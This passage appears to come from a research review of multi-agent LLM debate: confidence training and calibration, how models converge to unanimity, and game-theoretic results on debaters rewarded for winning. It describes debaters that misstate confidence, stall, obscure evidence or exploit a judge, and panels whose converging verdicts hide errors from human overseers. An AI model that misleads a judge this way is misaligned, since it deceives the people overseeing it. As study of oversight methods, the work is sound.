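Debate with confidence training beat ordinary debate by four to five points and the vote by one to two and a half. But the vote used untrained models, so some of the lead over it may come from training in general. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison, since both groups had training and varied first answers. In that comparison, confidence added about two points for Qwen and one for Llama. On the two benchmarks the researchers kept out of training, debate with confidence training still beat the vote by 1.5 to 6.2 points.

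Training also made the confidence values more informative. Before training, Qwen's right answers on a set of hard questions had higher confidence than its wrong ones about 58 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. After training, this rose to 75 per cent, and Llama's figure rose from 64 to 76. The theorem requires roughly this property, which the untrained models had only weakly.

### Showing confidence without training

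*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested whether just letting untrained agents see one another's confidence helps. Three different models solved logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies, or a spy who may do either. The agents argued about one character at a time and revised their answers, with their self-reported confidence either hidden or visible. Across 745 games, visible confidence was associated with a 2.3-point increase in the share of characters identified correctly (standard error 1.7) and a 2.5-point increase in agreement on the researchers' scale (standard error 1.5). Neither change was statistically significant.

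This is only weak evidence that seeing confidence has no effect. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of more than five, a range that includes the gains from confidence training. The choice of team may also have made confidence less useful. The default team had one strong, one average and one weak model, and all three had reported moderate confidence in earlier solo tests, so the agents could hardly have identified the strong one from those numbers.

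Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Each debater gave a reason, an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. In each of two further rounds, it read the whole exchange and answered again. Either the debater stated its score, or the software computed it from the probability that the model had assigned to the words of its answer. Lin and Hooi then recalibrated the scores. Their most dependable method, Platt scaling, fits a curve to held-out questions so that, for example, a raw score of 95 becomes 70 if the model is right 70 per cent of the time when it gives that score. The averages below cover four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and use the scores that the debaters stated.

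| Final accuracy | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Group, no confidence | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Group, raw confidence | 73.3% | 77.0% |
| Group, calibrated confidence | 74.5% | 78.2% |
| Average debater, no confidence | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| Average debater, calibrated confidence | 73.7% | 77.6% |

The first and third rows differ in how the final answer was chosen as well as in what the debaters saw. When two debaters still disagreed at the end, the version without confidence picked one of their answers at random, and the other version picked the more confident debater's. A random pick has the same expected score as the average debater, so the last two rows show how much the selection rule matters. The average debater gained a little over three points and choosing by confidence added less than one, so most of the improvement happened during the discussion. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio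 (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, found something similar when they applied the selection rule alone, to debates in which the agents had not seen each other's confidence. The results stayed within a point of ordinary debate on all five of their benchmarks.

Lin and Hooi also told their debaters to pay special attention to the confidence scores and to look harder at answers with low ones. Some of the gain may come from that extra scrutiny. Debate did not always beat the better model working alone. On the hardest arithmetic problems, Phi-4 scored 76.0 per cent by itself and 73.0 per cent in the debate with calibrated, stated confidence.

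Lin and Hooi's best evidence that the quality of confidence scores matters comes from the computed scores. In debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on general knowledge, they looked at cases where only one debater was right and the two scores differed. Before any discussion, the right debater had the higher raw score 61 per cent of the time. Among disagreements that remained after a round of debate, the figure was only 27 per cent, so a reader who trusted the more confident debater would usually have been misled. With Platt scaling, the figures were 67 and 57 per cent, and final accuracy was 83.5 per cent instead of 80.1.

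### How a panel loses its disagreement

Lin and Hooi's debaters also agreed more often when they could see each other's confidence. With Llama on general knowledge questions, the share of debates that ended in agreement rose by around 11 per cent. Here the debaters mostly agreed on right answers, but agents can also converge without becoming more accurate.

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) tested how seven models from seven providers decided whether 600 computer programs were correct. Each program's full test suite supplied the true answer. The models first voted independently, then discussed their verdicts for three rounds. In each round, every model received the other six verdicts in random order and without names, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each but no confidence values. The experiment therefore tests how discussion affects the confidence an observer would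 infer from the vote, not the confidence the models state.

On the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, the results were:

| | Before discussion | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Vote unanimous | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| Wrong majorities | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong and unanimous | 8 | 22 |

Discussion corrected two wrong decisions and made no correct ones wrong, while unanimity rose by 60 points. Nearly all of that rise came in the first round, when models that changed their verdict moved towards the majority of their peers 96.3 per cent of the time.

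The change in the last row is the worrying one for a human overseer. An overseer who has time to check only some of the decisions can use split votes as an easy hint about which to check. Before the discussion, at least one model had dissented from 16 of the 24 wrong decisions. Afterwards, no model dissented from any of the 22 wrong decisions, so an overseer who checked only split votes would have found none of them.

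On these 291 programs, dissent was a rather poor hint that the majority was wrong, because most votes were split. The majority was wrong on about 9 per cent of split votes and 7 per cent of unanimous ones. Narrow splits were a much better hint. Among all 600 programs, the first majority was wrong on 34.7 per cent of the votes that split four to three and on 14.5 per cent of the rest. An overseer who checked the 98 narrow votes, a sixth of the total, would have found about a third of the errors. The 291 programs include few narrow votes, because the models' unreadable responses came disproportionately on contested programs. The smaller set therefore probably understates what the panel lost.

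The models converged even without seeing one another's arguments or verdicts. Shu repeated the first round under several conditions and compared them on the 280 programs with usable verdicts throughout. Unanimity rose from 43.2 per cent to 83.6 per cent when each model only took a second look, to about 90 per cent when the models also saw the others' verdicts, and to about 94 per cent when they saw reasoning too. The second look therefore accounted for most of the increase. The displayed verdicts influenced which verdict the models agreed on. When the models saw made-up verdicts unrelated to the program, 89.5 per cent of their changes were towards the majority of those verdicts.

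The remedy is to record the first, independent verdicts and use them to decide what to check. Shu also tried replacing one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. Before the discussion, this corrected the majority's decision on two programs, depending on whose vote it replaced. After one round, two decisions were still close enough for a single vote to change, but the test result changed neither. After the second round, no decision was that close.

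### When confidence adds only agreement

Confidence values can raise accuracy when they separate right answers from wrong ones on the question being debated, and when 80 per cent means about the same from each agent. Newer models do not reliably meet even the first condition. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5, in the roles of sceptic, advocate and subject expert, decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. After they had read one another's arguments, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness was only 0.10. Answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for answers between 0.6 and 0.7. Giving more weight to the most confident answers would have favoured some of the less accurate ones. If every agent always reports 0.9, the expected belief in Choi's model again does not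 change.

Judges need to be particularly careful with the confidence that agents report after a discussion. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. A model that changed its mind usually became much more confident, and a model that defended its answer under criticism did not become less confident. The debates still corrected the first speaker in 577 cases where it had been wrong with more than 90 per cent confidence. But if agents end up at least as confident whether they change their answers or keep them, a judge can learn little from their final confidence about how well those answers stood up to criticism.

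Two agents who agree after talking also give an observer less evidence than two who agree independently. If each is 80 per cent sure and their errors are independent, the log-odds rule makes their shared answer 94 per cent likely to be right. Elahi and colleagues multiplied the combined log-odds by a discount factor fitted on held-out questions, and the best fit was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings. At the median factor of 0.65, the shared answer would be about 86 per cent likely to be right. With two agents, the discount lowers confidence in the chosen answer but doesn't change which answer is chosen.

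It is therefore safest to collect confidence values before the agents see one another's answers, when the values are closest to independent and disagreements are still visible. A later rise in confidence is informative if the agents have found a new reason or caught a mistake. If they have only noticed that the others agree, the group becomes more confident but no more likely to be right. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems that use uncertainty to slow this kind of agreement: one delays agreement when the agents' responses vary, and the other uses confidence to decide which arguments enter the discussion.

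## What two probabilities cannot tell a judge

Suppose two honest, calibrated experts each tell a judge that an answer is 80 per cent likely to be right, and the judge previously thought it as likely to be right as wrong. The judge cannot tell from these two probabilities alone how confident to be, because that depends on whether the experts relied on the same evidence. If they did, the judge should also put the probability at 80 per cent. If their evidence is independent, the two odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, which is the 94 per cent that the log-odds rule gives.

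### Overlapping evidence

The right belief can also fall outside the range of 80 to 94 per cent. Suppose both experts have read the same document, which favours the answer by 16 to 1, and each has also found a different piece of evidence against it worth 4 to 1. Each expert divides 16 by 4 and reports 80 per cent. Combining all the evidence means counting the document once and dividing 16 by 4 twice, which gives even odds, or 50 per cent. The table compares this case with three others, and in all four the separate pieces of evidence are independent given the truth.

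| Evidence both experts have | Further evidence each has alone | Each expert reports | All the evidence together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 for | None | 80% | 80% |
| None | 4 to 1 for | 80% | 94% |
| 16 to 1 for | 4 to 1 against | 80% | 50% |
| 4 to 1 against | 16 to 1 for | 80% | 98% |

A judge who knew how much the experts' evidence usually overlaps could discount their reports accordingly, as Elahi and colleagues did with their fitted factor. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, work out what reasons add beyond such a discount. In their model, each expert's evidence is a sum of independent pieces, and any two experts have a fraction ρ of their evidence in common. If t experts report only probabilities, a judge who starts from even odds should add up their log-odds and multiply the total by

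1/(1 + (t − 1)ρ).

If two experts share half their evidence, the factor is 2/3, so two reports of 80 per cent should leave the judge at 86 per cent. That figure is right on average, but too high in some cases and too low in others. A judge who also hears the reasons can see which pieces of evidence the experts share and count each piece once.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that having the experts' reasons as well as their probabilities moves the judge's log-odds further towards the truth, in expectation, whenever ρ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Reasons add nothing at 0, where there is no overlap in evidence to correct for, or at 1, where every expert has the same evidence. For two experts the gain is modest. If each would be right 80 per cent of the time alone and ρ is one half, their formulas imply that a judge with both probabilities is right 83.4 per cent of the time, and a judge who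 also has the reasons is right 84.9 per cent of the time.

The gain from hearing experts' reasons can be larger with more experts. On probabilities alone, the judge in this example can be right at most 88.3 per cent of the time, however many experts report. With reasons, the limit depends on how quickly later experts run out of new things to add. If they run out as fast as the model allows, the limit is still 88.3 per cent, but the judge reaches it with fewer experts. At an intermediate rate, the limit is 91.7 per cent.

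In this model, one expert's reasons are useless on their own, because the judge has to compare them with another expert's to find the overlap. An expert also gains nothing by giving reasons, since explaining takes effort and a judge who trusts the expert would adopt the same probability without an explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore propose that the judge commit in advance to ignoring any report without reasons.

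### Complementary evidence

Overlap leads a judge to count evidence twice. Probabilities can also leave evidence out, as they did with Chu and Shen's two connectors. In a simpler version, two experts each see a different random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the question is whether the bits match. Each expert reports 50 per cent whatever their own bit is, though anyone who knew both bits would know the answer.

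Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, score a piece of evidence by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the answer is right with how probable it is if the answer is wrong. They call pieces of evidence complementary if their combined score differs from the sum of their separate scores. The two bits are complementary because each scores zero alone, but together they settle the question. The model in *Tell Me Why* excludes such cases because it assumes that the pieces are independent given the answer, so their combined score always equals the sum of their separate scores.

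Complementary evidence can also leave both experts leaning the wrong way. In an example that Dietrich and Spiekermann adapt from other economists, a committee should accept a candidate who is politically moderate and reject an extremist. One member gets the impression that the candidate is far to the left, and another gets the impression of someone far to the right, so each has a reason to vote for rejection. But if both impressions are noisy readings of the same position, the most likely explanation is that they erred in opposite directions and the candidate is near the centre. A judge who heard the two impressions would therefore accept the candidate, but if told only each member's low probability that the candidate is moderate, would combine the two into an even lower one.

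### Agreement without pooling

Two theorems bear on whether the experts could solve this by continuing to talk while exchanging only probabilities. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two people with the same priors can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities and updating on what they hear. They agree after finitely many steps, as long as each could have observed only finitely many things.

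A small example shows how much someone can learn from a bare number. Somebody draws one of six balls numbered 1 to 6, and the claim in question is that it is ball 3 or ball 4. Alice learns only whether the number is from 1 to 3 or from 4 to 6. Bob learns only whether it is from 1 to 4 or is 5 or 6. The ball drawn is number 1.

Alice says "one third". Bob learns nothing from this, because she would have said it for either range. Bob says "one half", so Alice learns that the number is at most 4. She says "one third" again. If her range were 4 to 6, she would now know that the ball was number 4, so Bob infers that it is 1, 2 or 3 and changes his own answer to one third. He has learned everything relevant that Alice knew from her second announcement, even though it was the same as her first.

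With the two bits, both experts begin the same conversation at 50 per cent, so they already agree and learn nothing by repeating the number. The theorems guarantee that the experts will agree, but not that their shared probability reflects everything they know between them. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a more favourable result by Kong and Schoenebeck, who found that experts can pool all their information by exchanging probabilities when their evidence is independent given the truth.

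The failure with the bits depends on exact symmetry. If the bit that Alice sees has a 60 per cent chance of being 1, Bob will report 60 per cent when his own bit is 1 and 40 per cent when it is 0. Alice can then infer his bit from his report and work out the answer. Ideal reasoners can therefore often infer the evidence behind a probability, but they need to know what the other person would have reported in every possible case, and they need exact numbers. If Alice's bit had a 50.1 per cent chance of being 1, Bob would report either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent, and a judge who heard "about 50" could not tell which.

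### A crowd's votes and confidence values

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, prove that votes and confidence values can fail to identify the right answer even when an unlimited number of people report them honestly and calculate them perfectly. As an illustration, they asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Most people said yes to each question, which is right for Columbia but wrong for Philadelphia, because Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes and those who said no were about equally confident, so weighting the votes by confidence didn't correct the majority's error about Philadelphia.

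In an idealised version, the respondents share some background knowledge, and each also has a private clue that leads them to vote yes or no. They know how common each clue would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and they use Bayes' rule to work out how confident to be.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes, from background knowledge | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share who would vote yes if yes were right | 20/21 | 2/3 |
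| Share who would vote yes if no were right | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| Share who do vote yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 5/6 | 5/6 |

A judge who is given only votes and confidence values sees just the last three rows, which are the same for both questions although the right answers differ, so no formula applied to those rows can get both right. A judge who also knew the first three rows could answer both questions, because the two-thirds yes vote on Philadelphia is the share expected if the answer is no, and far below the share expected if it is yes.

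*Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) proves the general case by showing how to build such pairs. The method starts with any set of votes and confidence values, and any one answer. It divides each group of voters' share of the vote by the probability that group gives to the answer, then adds up the results. One divided by the total is the background probability at which the answer could be right and the voters could still give exactly these reports.

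For yes, the sum is 2/3 ÷ 2/3 plus 1/3 ÷ 1/6, which is 3, so the background probability of yes is the reciprocal, 1/3, as in the Columbia column. For no, the sum is 2/3 ÷ 1/3 plus 1/3 ÷ 5/6, which is 2.4, so the background probability of no is 5/12, as in the Philadelphia column. The recipe fails only if some voters give the chosen answer zero probability.

Prelec and colleagues avoid this problem by also asking each person what share of the others will vote yes. They choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer. In the idealised version, the average prediction for Philadelphia is that 81 per cent will vote yes, but only 67 per cent do, so the method picks no. For Columbia, the average prediction is 42 per cent and 67 per cent vote yes, so it picks yes.

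With two possible answers and ideal respondents, this always works unless everyone votes for the right answer. An answer gets a larger share of the vote when it is right than it would if it were wrong. Respondents aren't sure whether it is right, so they predict a share between the two, and on average they underestimate the vote for the right answer. The predictions contain no reasons, but they do contain information about who knows what. For example, someone who knows that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital can also guess that most people don't.

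The researchers tried the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48 per cent fewer errors, and less well on general knowledge, with 14 per cent fewer. On the 210 questions for which the researchers also recorded confidence, McCoy reports 21.1 per cent fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. (The journal article gives a larger reduction over 290 questions, but the three studies concerned had only 210 between them.)

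A judge of a debate can't apply this method directly, because with one debater on each side there is no vote share to compare with the predictions. The method also relies on honest predictions, but someone who wants an answer to win can deliberately understate how many votes it will get.

### Three ways a vote wastes evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe three ways a majority vote can make poor use of what the voters know. It overcounts widespread evidence, because evidence that more people hold affects more votes. It neglects evidential inequality, because a voter with strong evidence counts no more than one with weak evidence. And it neglects complementarity when few or no voters hold all the pieces of evidence that matter in combination.

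Suppose there are three pieces of evidence, worth −1, +0.5 and +2 in log-odds, where positive numbers favour the right answer. Anna has only the −1 piece, Ben has the −1 and +0.5 pieces, and Carla has only the +2 piece. Anna and Ben both vote for the wrong answer because of the −1 piece, and they outvote Carla, although the three pieces add up to +1.5. If the voters also reported their confidence and the group added up their log-odds, the total would be −1 − 0.5 + 2 = +0.5. The group would then get the answer right, but it would still count the −1 piece twice. And if the +0.5 and +2 pieces were together worth more than +2.5, neither the votes nor the reported confidence would reflect it, because nobody has both pieces.

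The art-price experiment is a real case of overcounting. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority vote did so only 10 per cent of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and Prelec and colleagues point out that a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from a half to about a quarter.

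Sharing evidence can reduce all three failures, even if people pass on only some of it. Suppose Ben and Carla end up with all three pieces, while Anna learns only of the +0.5 piece. Anna still votes for the wrong answer, but Ben and Carla now outvote her.

In Dietrich and Spiekermann's model of discussion, each person shares each piece of evidence with some probability, and others absorb what they hear with some probability. In their main example, someone with all five pieces of evidence would be right 86.8 per cent of the time, and no group, however large, can do better. Without discussion, their theorem guarantees that a growing group will approach this figure only if every member has more than an 87 per cent chance of holding each piece, which means that most members hold all five. With discussion, the guarantee holds even if members start with a 20 per cent chance of holding each piece,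 provided they keep sharing and absorb 85 per cent of what they hear.

### When sharing evidence makes a group worse

In simulations, Dietrich and Spiekermann also found that discussion made the majority less accurate in four situations: when each person starts with evidence that nobody else has, when people share very little but absorb nearly everything, when some evidence is much easier to share than the rest, and when some is much easier to absorb. In each case, accuracy fell because a few pieces of evidence spread much further than the others and counted too heavily in the vote.

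Sharing a little evidence can make a majority vote much less accurate than sharing none. Suppose nine voters each have one piece of evidence of the quality assumed in the simulations. Each voter is right 69 per cent of the time, and the majority is right 89 per cent of the time. If everyone also learns one voter's evidence and nothing else, the other eight voters improve to 76 per cent, but the majority falls to about 80 per cent because that one piece now influences every vote. If everyone learns all nine pieces, the group is right 93 per cent of the time.

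Complementary evidence is an exception. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that discussion can't create a new neglected combination out of evidence the group already had, because nobody loses evidence by talking. They recommend that every member share a substantial part of what they know and that the discussion not favour any kind of evidence, though some members may still talk more than others.

Honest people can also mislead a group by choosing what to share. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) gives an example in which five pieces of evidence favour option A and four favour option B, so A is better. Three people hold three pieces each. Two of them have two pieces for A and one for B, so they vote for A. The third has two for B and one for A, believes the others are making a mistake, and tells them about the two pieces for B. The others now each have three pieces for B and two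 for A, so they switch, and the group unanimously chooses the worse option. Since everyone now agrees, nobody has a reason to share their evidence for A.

Bauer and Haret prove that in very large groups the result depends on how much people know before the discussion starts. Suppose there are 100 pieces of evidence, 60 of them for A. If each person starts with 39, the group begins with a majority for A and ends up unanimous for B. Between them, the dissenters disclose all 40 pieces for B, and no supporter of A has more than 39 pieces to set against them. If each person starts with between 41 and 63 pieces, the majority also switches to B. But a few people hold more than 40 pieces for A, so they still disagree, disclose what they have and win the others back. (The theorem covers odd numbers of pieces, which rule out ties at the start.)

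The people in this model are rather naive, because they count the evidence they hear without considering that only dissenters offered it. But a judge who hears from only one side is in a similar position, and may not know how much evidence the speaker left out. In the three-person example, a speaker assigned to keep arguing for A would have prevented the mistake.

Whether people speak in turn matters too. *Deliberation and epistemic democracy* (Ding and Pivato, 2021) also studies groups in which only dissenters disclose evidence. The most reliable decision is the one the group would make if everybody disclosed everything. When one dissenter at a time discloses one piece, the group always reaches that decision if no two people hold the same evidence, at least one person's private evidence is evenly balanced, and the publicly known evidence doesn't already have everyone agreeing. When all dissenters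 can speak in the same round, the paper proves this only under stricter conditions, including that no more than four people have private evidence that leans either way. In larger groups, many one-sided disclosures at once can leave everyone agreeing on the wrong answer.

### Evidence that saves the judge work

All these models assume that people immediately see everything their evidence implies. Whether 8051 is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself) follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a reasoner like that is certain of the answer before any expert speaks and learns nothing about it from hearing the factors.

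A judge with limited time who hears an expert say "8051 is composite, 99 per cent" has to decide how far to trust the expert. If the expert instead says "83 times 97", the judge can check the answer with one multiplication, without knowing whether the expert is honest or calibrated, or whether two experts got the factors from the same place. Finding the factors takes much more work than checking them. Someone who divided 8051 by each prime in turn would succeed only at the 23rd, which is 83.

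The difference is clearest when experts disagree. If two equally reliable and equally confident experts give opposite answers on whether 8051 is prime, their answers cancel out. The factors, 83 and 97, would still settle the question, and only the expert who says 8051 is composite can supply them.

How much a reason helps depends on what the judge can do with it. The expert could also have said that 8051 is 90² − 7². A judge who remembers that a² − b² equals (a − b)(a + b) can get the factors 83 and 97 with almost no calculation. For a judge who has forgotten the formula, the plain product, 83 × 97, is more useful. None of the three voting failures covers this kind of gain, which comes from work that the expert has done and the judge can easily check.

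Some true answers are harder to support in this way. The number 8053 is prime, but no single multiplication shows it. An expert can say that none of the 24 primes up to 89 divides it, but the judge must either trust that statement or do 24 divisions. An opponent who claims that 8053 is composite should be able to name a factor. If a capable opponent can't, that is some evidence that the number is prime, but its strength depends on how hard the opponent looked.

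## Debaters who are rewarded for winning

The experts in the last section told the judge what they believed. Debaters trained to win may say whatever makes the judge choose their side. The judge can't learn anything from their verdicts, which are assigned, or from their confidence values, because Alice says "A, 99 per cent" and Bob says "B, 99 per cent" whichever answer is right. Trusting modest claims more than bold ones wouldn't help for long, because both debaters would start making modest claims.

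### Why free talk carries no information

A longer conversation doesn't help either if the judge can't check any of it. Suppose Alice wants the judge to pick A, Bob wants the judge to pick B, and at least one of them knows which is right. They can exchange any finite number of messages from a finite list, and lying carries no extra penalty.

For every possible conversation, the judge has some probability of picking A at the end. These probabilities make up the judge's rule, however complex it is. Given the rule, Alice and Bob play a game in which she tries to raise the probability that the judge picks A and he tries to lower it. That probability depends only on what they say, and they can say the same things whether A is right or wrong, so they play the same game in both cases.

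John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game between two players with exactly opposed aims has a value. Here the value is a probability, v. Each debater has a strategy that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Alice's keeps the judge's probability of picking A at v or above, whatever Bob does, and Bob's keeps it at v or below, whatever Alice does.

Suppose that Alice knows the answer and both debaters play as well as they can. If the judge picked A with a probability below v either when A was right or when it was wrong, Alice would switch to her safe strategy in that case. The probability is therefore at least v in both cases. Bob's own safe strategy keeps the average over the two cases at v or less, even if he knows nothing, so both probabilities must equal v. This means the judge picks A equally often whether it is right or wrong. The same reasoning works if Bob knows the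 answer instead.

If A has a prior probability p of being right, the judge is right with probability

pv + (1 − p)(1 − v).

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of them. A judge who ignored the debate and always picked the likelier answer would do at least as well. On a balanced test, the judge is right exactly half the time.

This argument is elementary rather than a published theorem, but economists treat its conclusion as familiar. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, states without proof that two senders with conflicting interests can convey no information when lying carries no penalty. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a related result about a sender who wants the other side to cooperate whatever the truth is. Such a sender always chooses the most persuasive message available, so its messages convey no information about the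 truth. This holds for any finite number of rounds.

The argument is about debaters who exploit whatever rule the judge uses. Current models don't always do this. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to keep to an assigned line of reasoning, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position. A judge may learn something from debaters like these, but training them to win would tend to remove that benefit.

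### When each debater knows half the answer

The proof only works if one debater knows the answer. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each see one of two random bits, as the experts did earlier, and that A is right if the bits match. The judge asks both to write down their bits without seeing what the other writes, and picks A if the reports match. Alice would like to lie when the bits differ, but she doesn't know when they do. If Bob reports honestly, whatever she writes will match his report half the time, so she gains nothing by lying. The same is true of Bob if Alice reports honestly. Both can therefore report honestly, and the judge will then always be right even though the debaters want opposite verdicts.

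This exception is fragile, because the debaters do no better by being honest than by lying. It also requires both debaters to write at the same time. If Bob hears Alice's bit first, he can report the opposite, and the judge will pick B every time. When debaters speak in turn and hear every message, no way of dividing the knowledge between them helps the judge. The last speaker chooses whichever message is best for its side, whatever it knows, so its knowledge can't affect the judge's choice. The speaker before it can foresee this and does the same, and so on back to the first message.

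With open roles, by contrast, the debaters care about winning rather than about which answer the judge picks. Suppose the judge accepts any answer they agree on, giving each debater half the reward, and tosses a coin when they disagree. Both could then name the true answer, but neither would gain or lose by switching to a false one, so training them to win would not push them towards the truth. It would do so only if a false answer were harder to defend.

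### Claims the judge can check

The proof also fails once the judge can check claims, because the debaters can no longer say the same things in every case. Bob can name the factors of 8051, which is composite, but nobody can name factors of 8053, which is prime, so the judge can tell the two cases apart.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave the classic result in 1986. As Vaccari summarises it, a decision-maker can rely on interested parties to make the right choice if they are well informed and would lose too much by misreporting. The judge can also learn from silence. If Alice could prove A whenever it was right, and she offers no proof, the judge can conclude that A is wrong.

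A judge can infer less from a debater's silence if correct answers sometimes can't be proved. Suppose A is right half the time, and Alice can prove it in 60 per cent of those cases. A judge who picks A when she offers a proof and B otherwise is right 80 per cent of the time, and errs only when A is right but Alice has no proof.

Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied an intermediate case. As Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024) note in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, the experts in that study can prove some kinds of message but not others. A limited ability to prove things can be useful when debaters are opposed, because it may be enough for one to refute the other's false claims. For example, if one debater claims that 8053 is prime, the judge can accept the claim unless the other names a factor.

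A protocol can build on this to make honesty a debater's best strategy on every question. Li and colleagues prove that their protocol does this when a human can check the smaller claims that support a debater's answer. A guarantee that held only on average could still leave debaters dishonest on a small fraction of questions.

### When lying is possible but costly

Some claims fall between free talk and proof because a debater can falsify them but loses something, such as credibility, by doing so. In Vaccari's model, two debaters know a number that measures how much better A is than B, so A is the right choice if the number is positive and B if it is negative. Each debater reports a number to the judge and loses more the further that number is from the true one.

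In the simplest version, a debater gains 1 for winning and is penalised by the distance between its report and the true number. When the reports point in opposite directions, the judge sides with the more extreme one. If the true number is above 0.5 or below −0.5, both debaters tell the truth, because the penalty for a lie large enough to win would exceed the gain from winning. Closer to zero, each debater sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. Vaccari's formulas imply that the judge chooses correctly 62.5 per cent of the time at 0.25, where each debater is truthful half the time, and 82 per cent of the time at 0.4. Penalising lies therefore lets the judge learn something from the reports, and the judge learns most when the two answers differ most.

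The model also has equilibria in which the judge is always right. Vaccari sets them aside because they need the judge to draw strange conclusions from unexpected reports. In one of them, if both debaters said A was slightly better, the judge would conclude that A was worse.

### Adding evidence and obscuring it

Even with real evidence, what the judge learns depends a lot on what the second speaker can do to the first speaker's case. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk compare two kinds of debate before an audience. In a constructive debate, the second speaker can only add information, while in a toxic debate, the second speaker can blur what the first has revealed, for example by casting doubt on it or changing the subject. The audience then sees only the blurred version. Both speakers decide in advance how their messages will depend on the truth, as if they had hired experts whose findings they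 couldn't alter.

When the speakers' aims are exactly opposed, constructive debate has an equilibrium that reveals the whole truth, because either speaker can reveal everything and so neither has to accept a partial picture that hurts its side. Toxic debate has an equilibrium that reveals nothing, because either speaker can make sure that the audience learns nothing. Both results hold whichever side the audience favours at the start. Proving that these are the only possible outcomes takes further assumptions about the audience and the speakers' preferences.

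An example shows the difference. Suppose A is right 30 per cent of the time, and the judge picks A whenever it is at least as likely as B. Alice arranges a test that always favours A when A is right, and also favours it three times in seven when it is wrong. A result in favour of A then makes A and B equally likely, so the judge picks A. This happens 60 per cent of the time, and A is right in only half of those cases. If Bob can add evidence, he arranges a second test that reveals the truth. If he can obscure Alice's test completely, he does that instead.

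| What the judge hears | Judge picks A | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 70% |
| Alice's test alone | 60% | 70% |
| Alice's test, and evidence Bob adds | 30% | 100% |
| Alice's test after Bob has obscured it | 0% | 70% |

Alice designed her test to help her win as often as possible, so although it is informative, it doesn't make the judge more accurate on its own. The judge becomes more accurate only when Bob adds evidence.

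*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) reaches a similar result for opposing senders who choose their tests at the same time and independently. With two possible answers, every equilibrium fully reveals the truth if the senders care what the judge believes and have a wide enough choice of tests. When they have only a few tests available, competition can leave the judge with less information than a single sender would have given.

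A judge with a written transcript can reread the first speaker's evidence, which makes AI debate more like the constructive kind. But the judge has limited time, and a debater can use some of it up.

### Debates too short for all the evidence

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study debates in which the judge has time for only part of the evidence. In their model, the right answer is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on some of the facts in a long list. Both debaters know every fact. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing up to N facts each. The model leaves out lies about the facts, because an opponent could point one out and the judge could check it. The judge updates by Bayes' rule but doesn't take into account that the debaters chose which facts to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

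If the right answer depends on N facts or fewer, the debaters do best by giving that answer, since either of them could reveal all those facts. But if it depends on N + 1 facts, the error on some questions is the largest possible in the worst case and one half on average.

Some questions are harder to argue from one side than from the other. Suppose a plan is safe only if ten conditions all hold, and each has an even chance of holding. In fact all ten hold, but each debater can reveal only three facts. The honest debater shows that three of the conditions hold, while the opponent talks about something irrelevant. The judge still sees only a 1 in 128 chance that the other seven all hold, and so sides with the wrong debater.

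Other questions stay unsettled until the last fact is revealed. If the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of conditions hold, and each has a 50 per cent chance of holding, a judge who knows all but one of them still gives each answer a 50 per cent chance. If each condition is unlikely to hold, the judge switches from confidence in one answer to confidence in the other each time a debater reveals one that does. A debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem, which makes the opponent spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix, or several turns if the fix has several parts.

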